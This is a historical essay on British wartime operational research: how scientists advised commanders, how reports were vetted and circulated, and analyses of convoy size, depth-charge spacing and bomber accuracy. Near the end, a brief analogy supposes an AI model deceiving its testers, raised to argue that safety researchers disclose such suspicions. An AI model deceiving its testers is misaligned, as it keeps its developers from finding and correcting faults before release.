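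The direct line between scientists and their commander worked fastest in 1940. Shortly before France fell, the War Cabinet pressed Dowding to send more of his fighter squadrons there. He asked Larnder's scientists for rough calculations, which showed how soon Fighter Command would stop being an effective force if it kept losing aircraft at the rate of the Battle of France. Dowding refused to give up the squadrons. The Air Ministry's historians call this a milestone because a commander had turned to his scientists on a serious question of policy. They also presume he used the figures to support a judgement he had already made. The scientists were serving their command's interests, as Larnder's rule required, and the War Cabinet had to bear that in mind when it read their figures.

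A commander could also limit what his section studied. Sir Richard Peirse, Harris's predecessor, asked for Bomber Command's section in August 1941 so that the command could put more bombs on the target for each aircraft it lost. The section therefore studied accuracy and losses. Another group, R.E.8, in the Ministry of Home Security's research department, was mainly responsible for assessing how much the bombs that hit their targets harmed German production. Its scientists studied photographs of the damage, compared it with what German bombs had done to British factories and estimated the output lost.

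The historians say that R.E.8 had this task because the department already understood the effects of raids on Britain. That was sensible, but it meant that Harris's own scientists had a narrower job, and the scientists who judged whether the bombing worked did not report to him.

| Scientists | Whom they answered to |
|---|---|
| Coastal Command's section | The Commander-in-Chief |
| Bomber Command's section | The Senior Air Staff Officer, later the Deputy Commander-in-Chief, with direct access to the Commander-in-Chief |
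| The Army's group, from May 1941 | The Ministry of Supply, as part of a radar laboratory; then that ministry and the War Office jointly |
| The Navy's scientists, from 1942 | The Admiralty in London |
| R.E.8 | The Ministry of Home Security, under the supervision of the Air Ministry's bombing directorate; the Air Ministry from early 1944 |

### The meeting on the 600-pound bomb

An adviser with access to the commander can raise only the matters he knows about. Contact between the scientists and the air staff was sometimes patchy when Coastal Command's staff approved the 600-pound bomb without consulting the section. The head of the section could have objected to the Commander-in-Chief, but by the time he heard of the bomb, he would have been arguing against a decision already made and the officers who had made it.

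The 600-pound bomb was meant to replace a depth charge that remained the best weapon of its type throughout the war. A bigger bomb's explosion reaches further, but an aircraft can carry only five 600-pound bombs for the weight of twelve depth charges, so each stick has fewer explosions. E. J. Williams's people spent their time working out trade-offs like this, and a few minutes from one of them might have stopped the project or at least delayed it.

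Bomber Command's scientists did have seats on the committees that dealt with jamming German radar, both at headquarters and at the Air Ministry. The decisions were difficult because a jammer carried in a bomber might blind a German radar set but might also give German fighters a signal to home in on, and nobody knew how much the Germans relied on any one set. The scientists brought together what was known from every source, including how well earlier measures had worked, and set it out so that the members could see what they had to judge.

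Not every headquarters welcomed the scientists. At Transport Command, whose section studied maintenance, signals and accidents, the technical officers greatly appreciated the reports, but some senior officers were wary of them because they feared that an advisory section was overstepping its role. The historians thought that good relations depended largely on the Commander-in-Chief's attitude, so a section that reported to him had little protection if he lost interest.

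### Civilians among officers

People usually argued that keeping the scientists as civilians preserved their impartiality. An officer who contradicted a superior might have to serve under him for years, whereas a physicist on loan to the RAF expected to return to a laboratory or university. Civilians could also stay longer. Officers rarely spent more than a year on a command's operations staff, but Dickins advised Harris for the whole of Harris's time at Bomber Command, which was more than three years. As a result, the scientists were often the only people at headquarters who remembered what the command had already tried.

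Some of the scientists disagreed. The officer in charge of Fighter Command's section said that senior officers would usually listen to an expert who knew the job, in or out of uniform. Taking the scientists into the RAF would have settled their pay, allowances, use of transport and compensation if the enemy wounded them, all of which caused the administrators trouble.

Overseas, the scientists received honorary commissions and generally wore uniform, which helped them move around near the front. Egypt and India had no precedent for professional people of officer status in civilian clothes, and there was always the risk of capture. But the head of the Mediterranean section thought that uniform gave a scientist none of its supposed privileges or safeguards and made it harder to talk to the ranks on equal terms. That mattered for research, because mechanics and radar operators often knew things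 that their officers did not. He thought a research worker should be a civilian on principle and wear uniform only when it was essential.

Honorary ranks could also produce odd results. In 1943 the zoologist Solly Zuckerman took about thirty people to Sicily to survey bomb damage. He became an honorary group captain, and several of his party became honorary wing commanders, equivalent in rank to the permanent head of a section at home.

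The historians recommended a short course in military manners for civilians, because ignorance of basic etiquette was likely to make officers hostile. Discipline within the sections was largely self-imposed.

### The Operational Research Centre

Because each section answered only to its own commander, nobody was in charge of the sections as a whole. The Air Ministry's Operational Research Centre circulated the reports that the commands agreed to release and exchanged information with the Americans, but it had no authority over the sections. Its meetings became less frequent and stopped after February 1943. The Air Staff revived them in January 1945.

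Early in the war this arrangement did little harm, and it kept outsiders from coming between a commander and his scientists. By mid-1943 the drawbacks were noticeable. The historians borrow a remark Tizard made in another context, about a healthy body with "no head" to control its growth or guide its efforts.

The newest theatres had the worst delays in getting scientists. RAF headquarters in India asked for three on 9 February 1942, and the first arrived on 29 October. The section in Cairo asked for more staff the same February but did not reach its full strength of 25 until May 1943, when the fighting in North Africa was almost over. The Allies had meant to take a small section with them when they landed in French North Africa in November 1942. The planners had not kept in touch with the Operational Research Centre, so the scientists were not ready, and the section did not get a head until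 April 1943.

A stronger central body could not have produced more scientists. The RAF had only about 200 scientific officers in all its commands at the end of March 1945, and the home commands had priority for reasons that a central body might also have accepted. But someone would at least have had the job of comparing Cairo's needs with those of Fighter Command's much larger section.

Methods such as Coastal Command's maintenance schedule also spread slowly. Fighter Command's scientists began their own study of manpower in 1942 and had to collect nearly all the data themselves. In July 1943 they sent observers to record every 15 minutes what each mechanic in a Mosquito squadron was doing. At the beginning of 1944 C. Gordon, the authority on the Coastal Command schemes, moved to the Air Ministry to extend them to the rest of the RAF. The historians cite this as work that would have benefited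 from unified direction.

### The ministry that supplied the scientists

Gordon moved to the staff of the physicist Sir George Thomson, whom the Air Ministry appointed as its scientific adviser in November 1943. Tizard had pointed out that summer that it was the only service ministry without a full-time scientific adviser. The Ministry of Aircraft Production objected. It had supplied the scientists in the sections and regarded itself as the RAF's source of scientific advice. Its Director of Scientific Research argued that, as the "producer" of the equipment, it should appoint and control every scientist who worked for the Air Ministry.

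Blackett's rule existed to resist the ministry's claim to control the sections. If that claim had succeeded, the people who reported on how radar sets and bombsights performed in battle would have answered to the ministry that developed them. The Air Staff replied that many operational and supply problems lay outside the ministry's competence, and that its system of control was alien to one in which sections answered to commanders. But it accepted that the RAF would have to keep drawing its scientists from the ministry until the war ended. The ministry also helped the sections through one of its deputy directors, R. S. Capon, who recruited staff for them throughout the war and kept them in contact with the technical establishments.

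The two sides put off the argument until the summer of 1945. They agreed, mainly at the suggestion of Air Marshal Sir John Slessor, that the Air Ministry's scientific adviser would deal with the use of equipment and the adviser at the Ministry of Aircraft Production would deal with research, development and production. The Air Ministry post was vacant at the time because Thomson had resigned in December 1944 and the Air Staff did not replace him until 1946.

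The agreement kept the producers from controlling the research sections, but it did not preserve Blackett's rule, because it put all the sections, including those in the commands, under the scientific adviser in London. In July 1964, according to Hansard, the Secretary of State for Defence went further and put the operational research of all three services under his own Chief Scientific Adviser.

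## How reports were written, commented on and circulated

Each section answered to its own Commander-in-Chief, who also decided which of its findings other commands could read. Larnder set out the procedure for Coastal Command in a memorandum, "O.R.S. Reports", on 9 June 1943, some six months after he took over the section there. The RAF's official history prints it as an appendix. He wrote it mainly to settle how reports should be sent outside the command, but much of it is about getting officers to accept a finding.

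### Drafting a report

Larnder pointed out that much of the section's advice never became a report. Analysts answered questions with a minute on a file, a note or a conversation, as any other branch did, and the staff put some of the analysts' figures into its own papers. Larnder had worked this way himself. According to an obituary, he drew graphs for Dowding the night before the argument over sending fighters to France.

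The scientists wrote a formal report when somebody asked for one, when they thought they ought to, or when several small investigations added up to a useful survey. Larnder wanted each report to have a definite purpose. If the purpose was to get something done, the report should estimate what the command would gain from it. Otherwise it might confirm whether a measure was working, set out principles for a plan whose outcome nobody could foresee, or establish the limits of a piece of equipment.

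The section's report on the spacing of depth charges, which the command accepted in March 1943, contained such an estimate. Crews claimed, and the air staff believed, that they could place a stick of charges within about 20 yards of the right point along the line of flight and 10 yards to either side. Photographs of attacks showed errors of 50 to 60 yards along the line and about half as much across it. This was partly because the command had told crews to aim ahead of the U-boat to allow for its movement. Crews overdid this, and the middle of the average stick fell some 60 yards ahead of the conning tower.

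The scientists recommended increasing the distance between charges from 36 feet to 100. A stick of six would then stretch over 500 feet instead of 180, so a crew that misjudged the range would have a better chance of dropping at least one charge near the U-boat. They calculated that this would increase kills by about 35 per cent. The command issued the report to its crews as a tactical memorandum.

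Larnder told his scientists to consult officers during an investigation and again on the draft report. He thought a scientist had to believe that his training gave him something the average officer lacked, or there was no point in having a section. But the scientist also needed "an equally firm belief" that officers had something he lacked.

An argument about radar in 1942 had shown how useful that advice was. The radar laboratory calculated that the range at which an aircraft could detect a ship or U-boat grew with the square root of the aircraft's height. Trials seemed to agree, so the air staff favoured flying high. Some squadrons objected that at about 5,000 feet, echoes from the sea hid any U-boat they could hope to find. The section analysed the contacts crews had made on operations and found that the squadrons had a point. Above 500 to 1,000 feet, the detection range grew much more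 slowly than the laboratory had predicted, while the area of sea echoes kept spreading. The best height was the one at which the detection range extended furthest beyond the sea echoes, and with the sets then in use, crews gained little by flying above 2,000 feet. The laboratory and the command's Signals Branch disputed this until the autumn, when the Germans introduced their radar detector.

Larnder also required a long report to begin with a four-part summary of the object of the work, the method, the conclusions and the recommendations. Under method, the scientist had to state how reliable the findings were, so that a busy reader could decide early how far to trust them. Detailed mathematics went into appendices. He insisted on positive recommendations wherever they applied, especially in the draft, when officers could still argue about them.

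### The court jester's privilege

A draft meant only for the command could be forcefully worded and cover almost any subject. Larnder wrote that a section enjoyed "the one supreme privilege of the court jester of old", because its members could say things that would be an insult to the sovereign if anyone else said them. He told them to use this privilege occasionally and never abuse it.

The main safeguard was that the branches a report concerned had to attach their comments before it went to a senior officer, so that he could study both together. Officers had dealt with Bomber Command's Essen report in much the same way the summer before. A branch that had read the report first could not complain that the scientists had gone behind its back. If it disagreed, its objections went up with the findings instead of replacing them.

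Larnder hoped officers would have few comments to attach, and made it a principle that each scientist should cover every point so well that officers would only need to agree. This saved the commander from settling arguments that two people could have settled between themselves. It also meant that when a branch made no comment, the commander could not tell whether it had accepted the finding or had persuaded the scientist to weaken it.

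There is good evidence that reports at Coastal Command were frank, both before and after the memorandum. Early in 1942 the section compared the average ranges at which different squadrons' radar detected targets. No. 502 Squadron, the only one properly trained for night work over the Bay of Biscay, had by far the worst results. Within six weeks the command withdrew it from operations to give it new equipment.

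In 1944 the air staff planned to keep U-boats away from the Normandy landings by patrolling a narrow belt of sea from southern Ireland to Brittany so often that no U-boat could cross it. The scientists objected that bad wewould interrupt the flying and U-boats would slip through the gaps. They wanted patrols over a much deeper area, and the staff in effect adopted this by extending the patrols to the Bristol Channel and the south-western approaches to the English Channel.

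The section had been contradicting the staff since its first months, so Larnder was probably writing down an existing habit more than creating one. The habit lasted partly because officers knew that the criticism would stay inside the building.

### Reports for other commands

A report could leave the command only with a covering letter from the air staff, except by special permission. The scientists sent their draft to the branch most concerned, suggested who should receive the report and asked the branch to write the letter. Once both sides had agreed on the letter and the wording of the report, the papers went to the Commander-in-Chief or, in his absence, the Senior Air Staff Officer. No one could duplicate the report until he approved. The Operational Research Centre then distributed it widely, unless the Commander-in-Chief had asked for a short list of recipients.

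Larnder thought this was sound because a report would carry more weight with both officers and scientists if the air staff stood behind it. He wrote that if the letter did not generally support the findings, the section had to accept that it had failed, because it had not convinced its own command on an important point.

He gave the example of scientists who establish the best way to use some piece of equipment, and also that "we have consistently used this equipment poorly". He wrote that other commands should hear about the best method, but that "no good will be served" by telling them about the poor use. In his view, the scientists should rewrite the report so that nobody could infer the poor use from it.

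The table applies his example to three findings that the section had made before he wrote the memorandum.

| Finding | What other commands could read | What the rewriting would remove |
|---|---|---|
| Depth charges exploded too deep (1941) | Attack U-boats on or near the surface, with shallow settings | Only about one attack in a hundred had definitely sunk its target |
| Crews aimed too far ahead of the U-boat (1942–43) | Allow less for its movement and space charges 100 feet apart | Errors along the line of flight were up to three times what the air staff believed |
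| One squadron's radar performed badly (1942) | The ranges that crews should expect from each type of set | The squadron trained for night work had the worst results |

The middle column is good advice, but a commander who read only that would have had little reason to think he needed it. Coastal Command's staff had been sure that its crews were accurate until the photographs came in. American and Canadian aircraft were also hunting U-boats, and their commanders would have checked their own crews if they had learned that a similar force had been badly wrong about its aim.

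Blackett would have restricted a report only for secrecy, but Larnder's rule went further. Larnder dealt with security separately and left it to the Operational Research Centre. The rewriting protected the command's reputation among people on its own side who could already read secret papers. An AI company that reviews its safety researchers' papers before publication has to decide whether it will also have them rewritten to protect its reputation.

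Coastal Command needed a good reputation because it was competing with Bomber Command for long-range aircraft. A rival could have quoted any admission of poor bombing or badly maintained radar. An officer who expected that might well have stopped giving the scientists his records, and then nobody would have found these faults.

The staff's support could also get recommendations carried out. In late 1941 only 40 per cent of the aircraft sent to escort convoys more than 600 miles out found them. The section recommended that ships and aircraft guide each other by radio. When early attempts failed, the scientists found that the usual cause was aircraft being unable to contact the ships, mostly because of problems such as wrong codes and too few staff. Headquarters used these findings to press for better training and practice. In the last four months of 1943, fewer than one per cent of escorts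 that used the main procedure missed their convoys. The Navy's ships had to cooperate, so it presumably helped that the request came from a headquarters and not only from its scientists.

But outsiders had reason to be wary of the reports that reached them. In the winter of 1942–43 Coastal Command had to defend its Biscay patrols against critics who thought they diverted aircraft from threatened convoys and from the bombing of Germany. Its scientists strongly backed the patrols and predicted that they would be decisive. Events largely supported them. Allied aircraft sank 28 U-boats there between May and early August 1943, although crews never found U-boats at night as efficiently as the section had expected. Under Larnder's rule, however, a sceptic at the Air Ministry could not have known whether the section had also written a less favourable report that was not sent out because it never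 got a covering letter.

Scientists probably passed on in person some of what the reports left out. Canadian scientists worked in Coastal Command's section for a year or more and would have seen the drafts. Scientific advisers from the different services met a few times in 1943 at the Royal Society, on what the official history calls a "demi-official" basis. The United States Navy's Operations Research Group (ORG 1945) argued that ideas and people should move freely between the field and headquarters. A scientist who has moved can tell new colleagues what went wrong at the last place without anyone having to sign a letter.

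### Reports for aircrews

Blackett had wanted reports to reach the aircrews to raise the "tactical education of the men on the job". Larnder did not mention aircrews, and he required the same approval for circulation inside the command as outside it. In two years the default had changed from circulating reports unless they were secret to holding them until a senior officer agreed.

Blackett and Larnder were partly writing about different documents, since Blackett had in mind periodical surveys and Larnder was most concerned about criticism of the command. Coastal Command crews did receive results, including those of the report on depth-charge spacing. In the Indian Ocean, two scientists wrote articles for a quarterly review of operations, which is closer to what Blackett described. The section in South-east Asia produced a humorous manual on radar coverage called "Polar Diagrams while you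 wait".

### The tanks at Mortain

In Normandy in August 1944, Army analysts checked the results of an air force command. German armour had attacked near Mortain to cut off the American troops who had broken out to the south, and British Typhoon fighter-bombers had attacked it with rockets. The RAF's Second Tactical Air Force claimed to have destroyed 89 tanks and probably another 56 tracked vehicles. The Army's No. 2 Operational Research Section, which served Sir Bernard Montgomery's 21 Army Group, went to check these claims. A team from the air force was there too, and Copp writes that the competition was "not entirely friendly".

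The Army's team searched the lanes for eight days and borrowed a light aircraft to make sure it had missed nothing. It found 43 tanks and three self-propelled guns. Rockets had hit seven of the tanks, American ground forces had destroyed 19, and crews had abandoned seven undamaged. The analysts accepted that air attack might have frightened some crews into leaving their tanks, but that could not account for the pilots' claims.

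Air force headquarters was furious about the Army's report, although its own researchers had reported in June that an average pilot, in the best conditions, was lucky to put his rockets inside a circle 150 yards across. The RAF attached an official "Addenda" to the report, in which it accepted the facts but said it would be wrong to base any recommendations about weapons, tactics or doctrine on them.

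This was Larnder's rule about comments applied between two services. The RAF recorded its objection, and readers of the report could see that it had not disputed the count. If the analysts had worked for Second Tactical Air Force under Larnder's procedure, they would have needed a covering letter from the officers who had made the claims.

After the objection, the Army still had findings that the RAF would not act on, so Basil Schonland, Montgomery's scientific adviser, negotiated an agreement for joint investigations. Army and RAF analysts wrote four reports together over the following months and agreed on the evidence each time. One found that pilots would have to fire 350 rockets, in 44 sorties, for an even chance of hitting a small gun position, or about one chance in 500 for each rocket.

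The Operational Research Group's *Operational Research in Northwest Europe* (1946) opens with a candid history that the Army's scientists wrote of their own work. They described their study of Operation Goodwood, a big attack near Caen in July 1944, as a failure, because the battle was too large for so few people to study. They learned from it to start in good time, study the orders beforehand and watch the fighting. They had written the history for other scientists in the department of the Scientific Adviser to the Army Council, but he decided that it deserved more readers. He left the text unedited and added a foreword warning that it was in no sense an official document. This was less risky once the war was over, but a similar warning might have let Coastal Command share a mistake without rewriting the report.

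### When the commander was at fault

Larnder's procedure worked best when the fault lay below the commander. The Commander-in-Chief lost nothing by hearing that No. 502 Squadron's radar had fallen behind, whoever was to blame. But he also decided what the section studied, received its criticism and controlled whether anyone else could see it. When his own policy was the mistake, the scientists could tell him so privately, but if he disagreed, Larnder's procedure gave them no one else to take the criticism to.

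So a good deal depended on the officer. When Army analysts measured artillery accuracy in a Canadian attack in the autumn of 1944, they found errors far larger than anyone had suspected. The senior gunner at First Canadian Army was eager to use the results, and the analysts' section worked closely with that army for the rest of the war. At Bomber Command, if Dyson's account to Web of Stories was fair, Dickins, the head of the section, never used his freedom to speak frankly.

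## Advising without authority to decide

Larnder's scientists could contradict their commander in private but could not overrule him, and Blackett had never wanted them to. His third term was that scientists advise and officers decide. In the 1941 memorandum he mostly assumed this rather than arguing for it. He described scientists who were "able to give useful advice" and left the executive posts to officers.

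The Air Ministry's historians found that senior scientists in the sections could strongly influence operations but "rarely, if ever" acted as anything other than advisers. However, the historians relied on accounts in which a scientist who had in effect given orders would have had little reason to admit it. The line between advising and deciding could also blur in a busy room, as when a civilian chose the height for the fighters that found the Dornier at 18,000 feet.

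### Reasons for staying out of command

The officer who ordered an attack, not the scientist who had recommended it, had to answer for the crews who did not come back. A commander also had to weigh things that no analyst had counted, such as whether tired crews would trust a new tactic.

Philip Morse, the physicist who led the United States Navy's wartime group, made the same argument about administrators in general in *Must We Always Be Gadgeteers* (Morse, 1950). He wrote that making an executive decision is not a scientific activity. Politics, morale and personalities nearly always affect the decision, and it often matters more that somebody decides than how they decide. Scientists are sceptical and impatient with arbitrary decisions, which administrators have to make. Morse concluded that the two should work close together, so that the scientist would learn which parts of an operation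 could not change, and why.

Trust was another reason to deny scientists the power to decide. A scientist who could give orders would have been a rival to the officers whose failures he was studying, and those officers controlled the records. Even advisers without power met suspicion, as at Transport Command, and HistoryNet writes that the scientists never completely overcame it, though their results won respect. *The heuristics of war* (Thomas, 2007) argues that they studied the military's ways of planning and worked within them, rather than trying to replace them with their own.

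Having no branch to run also left the scientists free to look for problems, whereas an officer in an executive post had to deal with whatever reached his desk that day. Brian McCue, reviewing *Blackett's War*, contrasts the scientists' success in finding the vital problems themselves with a view in the services that they should speak only when spoken to. Blackett's term therefore let the scientists ask about anything, although they had no power to make decisions.

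### How to write advice an officer can use

In his May 1943 note on methodology, Blackett explained to the sections how to produce such advice. He thought analysts could seldom calculate the best tactic from first principles, because too many factors affect a military operation and nobody knows most of the quantities involved. He advised them to start from what the forces were already doing and estimate how much the result would change if one thing changed.

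In symbols, let Y be the result, such as U-boats sunk in a month, and let X1, X2 and so on be the things that affect it, such as hours flown or the depth setting. For small changes,

ΔY ≈ s1 × ΔX1 + s2 × ΔX2 + …

where Δ means "the change in" and s1 is the amount by which Y changes for each unit of change in X1. Analysts do not need a complete theory of the battle to estimate s1. They can compare past operations that differed in X1 and were otherwise much alike.

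This method suited an adviser because a commander who knew what he would gain from one change could weigh it against drawbacks the analyst had not counted. The estimate of what Coastal Command would gain by spacing its depth charges more widely was advice of this kind. But operations seldom differ in only one respect, and an estimate based on small differences may not hold for a large change.

Blackett's 1950 article addressed people who hoped to do such work in government and industry. He kept the same division between advising and deciding, with the executive of a ministry or firm in the commander's place.

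Blackett also held that an analyst should recommend an action only if he would take it himself in the executive's position. Otherwise, Blackett thought silence better than "academic doubt", since a list of reservations gives an executive nothing to act on. *An expert's advice to experts about giving advice* (2018) quotes him as saying that the adviser's job "is to improve matters if he can, and if he cannot, to say nothing", though it gives no source for the remark.

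### The size of convoys

Blackett's group at the Admiralty applied this test to the size of Atlantic convoys. He described the work in "Recollections of Problems Studied, 1940–1945", which INFORMS dates to 1953, and the history site Weapons and Warfare summarizes his account at length.

U-boats sank so many ships in the autumn of 1942 that the group looked for a remedy that would not have to wait for more aircraft. Its measurements of how well warships and aircraft protected convoys led it to ask whether the convoys were the right size. The Admiralty believed that large convoys were more dangerous. It thought about 40 merchant ships was best and allowed no more than 60. A rule of thumb, whose origin nobody seemed to know, set the number of escorting warships at 3 + N/10, where N was the number of merchant ships.

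Blackett noticed that the rule was inconsistent with the belief that small convoys were safer. Under the rule, three convoys of 20 merchant ships would each have five escorts. If the Navy combined them, the 60 ships would have 15 escorts, but the rule gave a convoy of that size only nine.

The group then compared small and large convoys from the previous two years. Convoys with fewer than 40 ships averaged 32 ships and had lost 2.5 per cent of them. Larger convoys averaged 54 ships and had lost 1.1 per cent. At those rates, sending 1,728 ships in 54 small convoys would lose about 43 of them, and sending them in 32 large convoys would lose about 19.

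The figures could still have misled. Large convoys might have sailed in quieter months, or on safer routes, or with faster ships. The group therefore spent several weeks collecting evidence about how U-boats attacked, including the accounts of captured crews. It divided the danger to a merchant ship into three chances:

chance of being sunk = (chance that a U-boat sights the convoy) × (chance that it gets past the escorts) × (chance that it then sinks this particular ship)

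U-boats were nearly as likely to sight a small convoy as a large one. A U-boat that got inside sank about the same number of ships whatever the convoy's size, because there were always more targets than it could attack. Each ship in a large convoy was therefore less likely to be sunk. A U-boat's chance of getting past the escorts depended on the number of escorts per mile of the convoy's perimeter.

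The last finding matters because a convoy's perimeter grows more slowly than its number of ships. If the spacing stays the same, quadrupling the number of ships quadruples the convoy's area but only doubles its perimeter. The table shows this for Blackett's example, with the perimeter of a 20-ship convoy set to 1.

| Merchant ships | Escorts | Perimeter | Escorts per unit of perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
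| 20 | 5, by the rule | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 7, by the rule | 1.41 | 4.9 |
| 60 | 9, by the rule | 1.73 | 5.2 |
| 60 | 15, from three small convoys | 1.73 | 8.7 |

The old rule happened to give convoys of different sizes almost the same protection per mile. If convoys really sailed with the escorts it prescribed, a large convoy should have lost about as many ships as a small one, and the loss rate for 54 ships should have been about 1.5 per cent. The actual rate was lower, at 1.1 per cent. By combining three convoys, the Navy could strengthen the screen by about two-thirds, or keep it as it was and free six escorts.

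Blackett relied on more than the statistics when he recommended the change. According to McCue, he asked himself what size of convoy he would want his children in if they had to sail to America, and he chose a large one. McCue adds that another analyst supplied the argument about the perimeter only afterwards. Blackett himself counted it among the evidence the group gathered to persuade the Admiralty. In both accounts, the statistics came first and the explanation followed.

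The Navy issued new orders in the spring of 1943, after what Blackett called "some weeks of earnest argument", and convoys of up to a hundred ships were soon crossing the Atlantic. This was quick for a reversal of established doctrine, but the evidence had been accumulating in the Admiralty's records for two years before anybody compared it.

The Admiralty had ignored an earlier mathematical study of convoy defence. Waters, in *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, describes how Lieutenant Commander Appleyard, an electrical engineer in civilian life, made the study during the First World War. The Admiralty printed it early in 1918, and Waters found it in the vaults after 1945. Appleyard had no more authority than Blackett, but Blackett had a post in which he could keep arguing for weeks.

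McCue credits the larger convoys with a dramatic fall in losses, but they cannot have been the only cause. More long-range aircraft, better radar and additional warships arrived in the same months. The Allies sank 42 U-boats in May 1943, after which the Germans temporarily withdrew from the attack (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025, *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*).

### Slide-rule strategy

Blackett's report on convoys also contained a calculation that caused more trouble, about the Liberator, an American bomber with the range to protect convoys in mid-Atlantic. MacKay (2023), in *Slide-Rule Strategy*, found the figures in a paper dated 5 February 1943 for the Cabinet's Anti-U-boat Warfare Committee.

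Blackett asked what one Liberator could achieve before it was lost or worn out, which took about 45 flights over the Atlantic. Convoys had lost 75 ships in 43 days without air cover, or 1.74 a day, and 24 ships in 38 days with it, or 0.63 a day. The aircraft had therefore saved about 1.1 ships a day. They had made 147 flights in those 38 days, or about 3.5 for each ship saved, so one Liberator would save 13 ships in 45 flights. It would also make about 13 attacks on U-boats, of which 8 per cent would succeed, so it would sink one U-boat. Blackett reckoned that sinking it would save another three ships, for a total of 16.

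The estimate is rough because days with air cover may have differed from the others in weather or in the number of U-boats nearby, and because MacKay does not know where Blackett got the figure of three ships per U-boat. But even if the true total was half as large, saving eight merchant ships with one aircraft would have been remarkable.

Critics in Whitehall dismissed the paper as "slide rule strategy", and Blackett complained of an "allergy to arithmetic". The naval and air staffs nevertheless worked through it and submitted a new paper in which they asked for more aircraft. Harris, who would have had to give up bombers, replied that the proposals would, in his view, prevent only a negligible share of U-boat successes. MacKay objects that Harris offered no calculation to support this.

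Air Marshal Slessor, who took over Coastal Command that February, made the most thoughtful case against relying on the scientists' calculations. He called operational research "absolutely essential in any modern air force", but wrote that strategy by slide rule could only supplement, usefully, the strategic thinking that came from years of study and experience of war, and never replace it. Officers also understood how crews reacted to fear, fatigue and discomfort.

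Slessor was blunter when Blackett and E. J. Williams recommended more bombers for the patrols over the Bay of Biscay. He wrote that the scientists "must stick to their lasts". The Bay offensive was a bitterly contested battle, and he thought it dangerous to imagine that anyone could forecast the result "by doing sums".

McCue replies that Williams and Blackett had made correct forecasts about depth charges and convoys, and that events in the Bay mostly proved them right too. Slessor was still right that somebody had to judge what the calculations left out, including how the enemy would respond. His remark about lasts is harder to accept, because nobody had asked the scientists to reconsider the size of convoys.

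### Conviction and doubt

Asking which convoy he would put his children in forced Blackett to think about the consequences of being wrong, but it did not test whether he was. Donald Bennett, who commanded the Pathfinders, complained that scientists tended to have preconceived ideas and then set out to prove them. A scientist with a preconceived idea would willingly put his children in whichever convoy it favoured, even if the idea was wrong.

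The test also doesn't show how sure the analyst is. Suppose he thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that large convoys will halve losses and a 25 per cent chance that they will raise them by half. He should expect losses to fall by a quarter on average, so he would choose the large convoy for his children. He would make the same choice if he were 99 per cent sure that large convoys would halve losses. But if he were only 75 per cent sure, his commander might want to try a few large convoys first or keep the old orders ready.

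The argument for large convoys was open to doubt because it assumed that U-boats would keep attacking in the same way. Their commanders usually slipped past the escorts and fired at ships from close range. Lloyd and colleagues examine an alternative that the Admiralty's anti-submarine staff had worked out in September 1940. The U-boats could stay about 8,000 yards from the centre of the convoy and fire at it as a whole, a method the Navy called "browning". The escorts would then be no barrier, and a convoy with four times as many ships would look twice as deep from the side, so a torpedo would be twice as likely to hit something.

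Lloyd and colleagues simulated such an attack on SC107, a convoy of 42 merchant ships that a pack of 14 U-boats found in the autumn of 1942. The pack actually sank 15 ships over four days, or 1.1 per U-boat. In the simulation, 16 U-boats fired 64 torpedoes within about a minute and sank 29 ships, or 1.8 per U-boat. Lloyd and colleagues warn against reading the figures too precisely, and the result depends on the escorts' radar being unable to detect a U-boat at that distance.

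Even so, large convoys might have been the better choice. If the Navy combined four convoys into one, the Germans would have a quarter as many to find. A pack of the same size would score twice as many hits on each convoy it found, but total losses would still halve. The advantage would disappear only if the Germans could bring twice as many U-boats to each convoy. That was possible, since their system was designed to gather U-boats around any convoy that one of them had sighted, but they never adopted the massed attack.

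Blackett's directorate at the Admiralty reported this danger in a separate paper on how U-boats could do far more damage by attacking in groups under a commander on the spot. Larnder also made his scientists state how reliable their findings were. An analyst can therefore apply Blackett's test to the recommendation and still tell the commander what would make it wrong.

Blackett also had a good reason for distrusting doubt. Convoys sailed every week, so the Navy could not postpone the choice, and advising it to wait for better evidence was in effect advising it to keep the 60-ship limit. At the recorded rates, small convoys would have continued to lose more than twice as large a share of their ships as large convoys.

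Blackett's preference for silence is harder to defend. A commander needs to know that a method is failing even if nobody can suggest a better one, if only so that he stops relying on it. Williams's finding that few attacks sank a U-boat would have been worth reporting even without a new depth setting. If a safety researcher at an AI company suspected that a model was deceiving its testers, but could neither prove it nor correct it, Blackett's rule would require silence, and the company might release the model without knowing of the suspicion.

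### Whose aims

An adviser who leaves decisions to the commander usually accepts the commander's aims too, so he can make an organisation better at something it should not be doing. This was hardly a problem with convoys, because everybody in the Admiralty wanted fewer ships sunk. Even there, the loss figures left out some drawbacks, such as the strain on ports when many ships arrived together, but it was the Navy's job to weigh those.

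Agreement about aims was a large part of why operational research worked in wartime. After the war, Blackett and some of his colleagues, mostly on the political left, tried to apply it to social policy and largely failed. People who disagreed about the purpose of exports or public health could not settle their disagreement by measuring results.

The Liberator calculation shows the same limit during the war. Blackett could estimate how many ships an aircraft would save, but not how much bombing of Germany was worth giving up to save them. Harris believed that bombing could win the war, and no estimate of ships saved would have persuaded him unless he first accepted that shipping mattered more.

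Even so, commanders opened their records partly because scientists took their aims as given, and a scientist who challenged those aims every week would soon have learned very little. Blackett thought a scientist in this role could still question aims elsewhere. He opposed the area bombing of German cities and argued against it outside any command. Because he worked for the Admiralty, he could also put the Liberator figures before a Cabinet committee, where ministers had to choose between the claims of two commands. A scientist at Bomber Command who had reached the same result would have had to take it to Harris.

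## Bomber Command's analysts and the findings that were not acted on

Dyson estimated that Bomber Command took up about a quarter of the British war effort. Its scientists worked on terms close to Blackett's. They were based at headquarters with access to all the information on past operations, and their head, Basil Dickins, could see the Commander-in-Chief at any time. Some of their findings changed how the command fought, but others were not acted on. Dyson, who worked in the section, and the historian Randall Wakelam, who has read its files, give the two fullest accounts and disagree about why.

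### One aircraft in three

Bomber Command's operational research section was created partly because of a study by D. M. Butt of the War Cabinet secretariat. In the summer of 1941 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had Butt check bomber crews' reports against their photographs. Butt examined 650 pictures that crews had taken as they released their bombs between 2 June and 25 July. Of the aircraft whose crews said they had attacked their target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two in three over the French ports, one in four over Germany and one in ten over the Ruhr. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen under a new moon.

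About a third of the crews did not claim to have attacked the target, so only about two in nine of the aircraft sent out got within five miles of it. A circle of that radius covers nearly 80 square miles, so an aircraft could count as a success and still have bombed open country.

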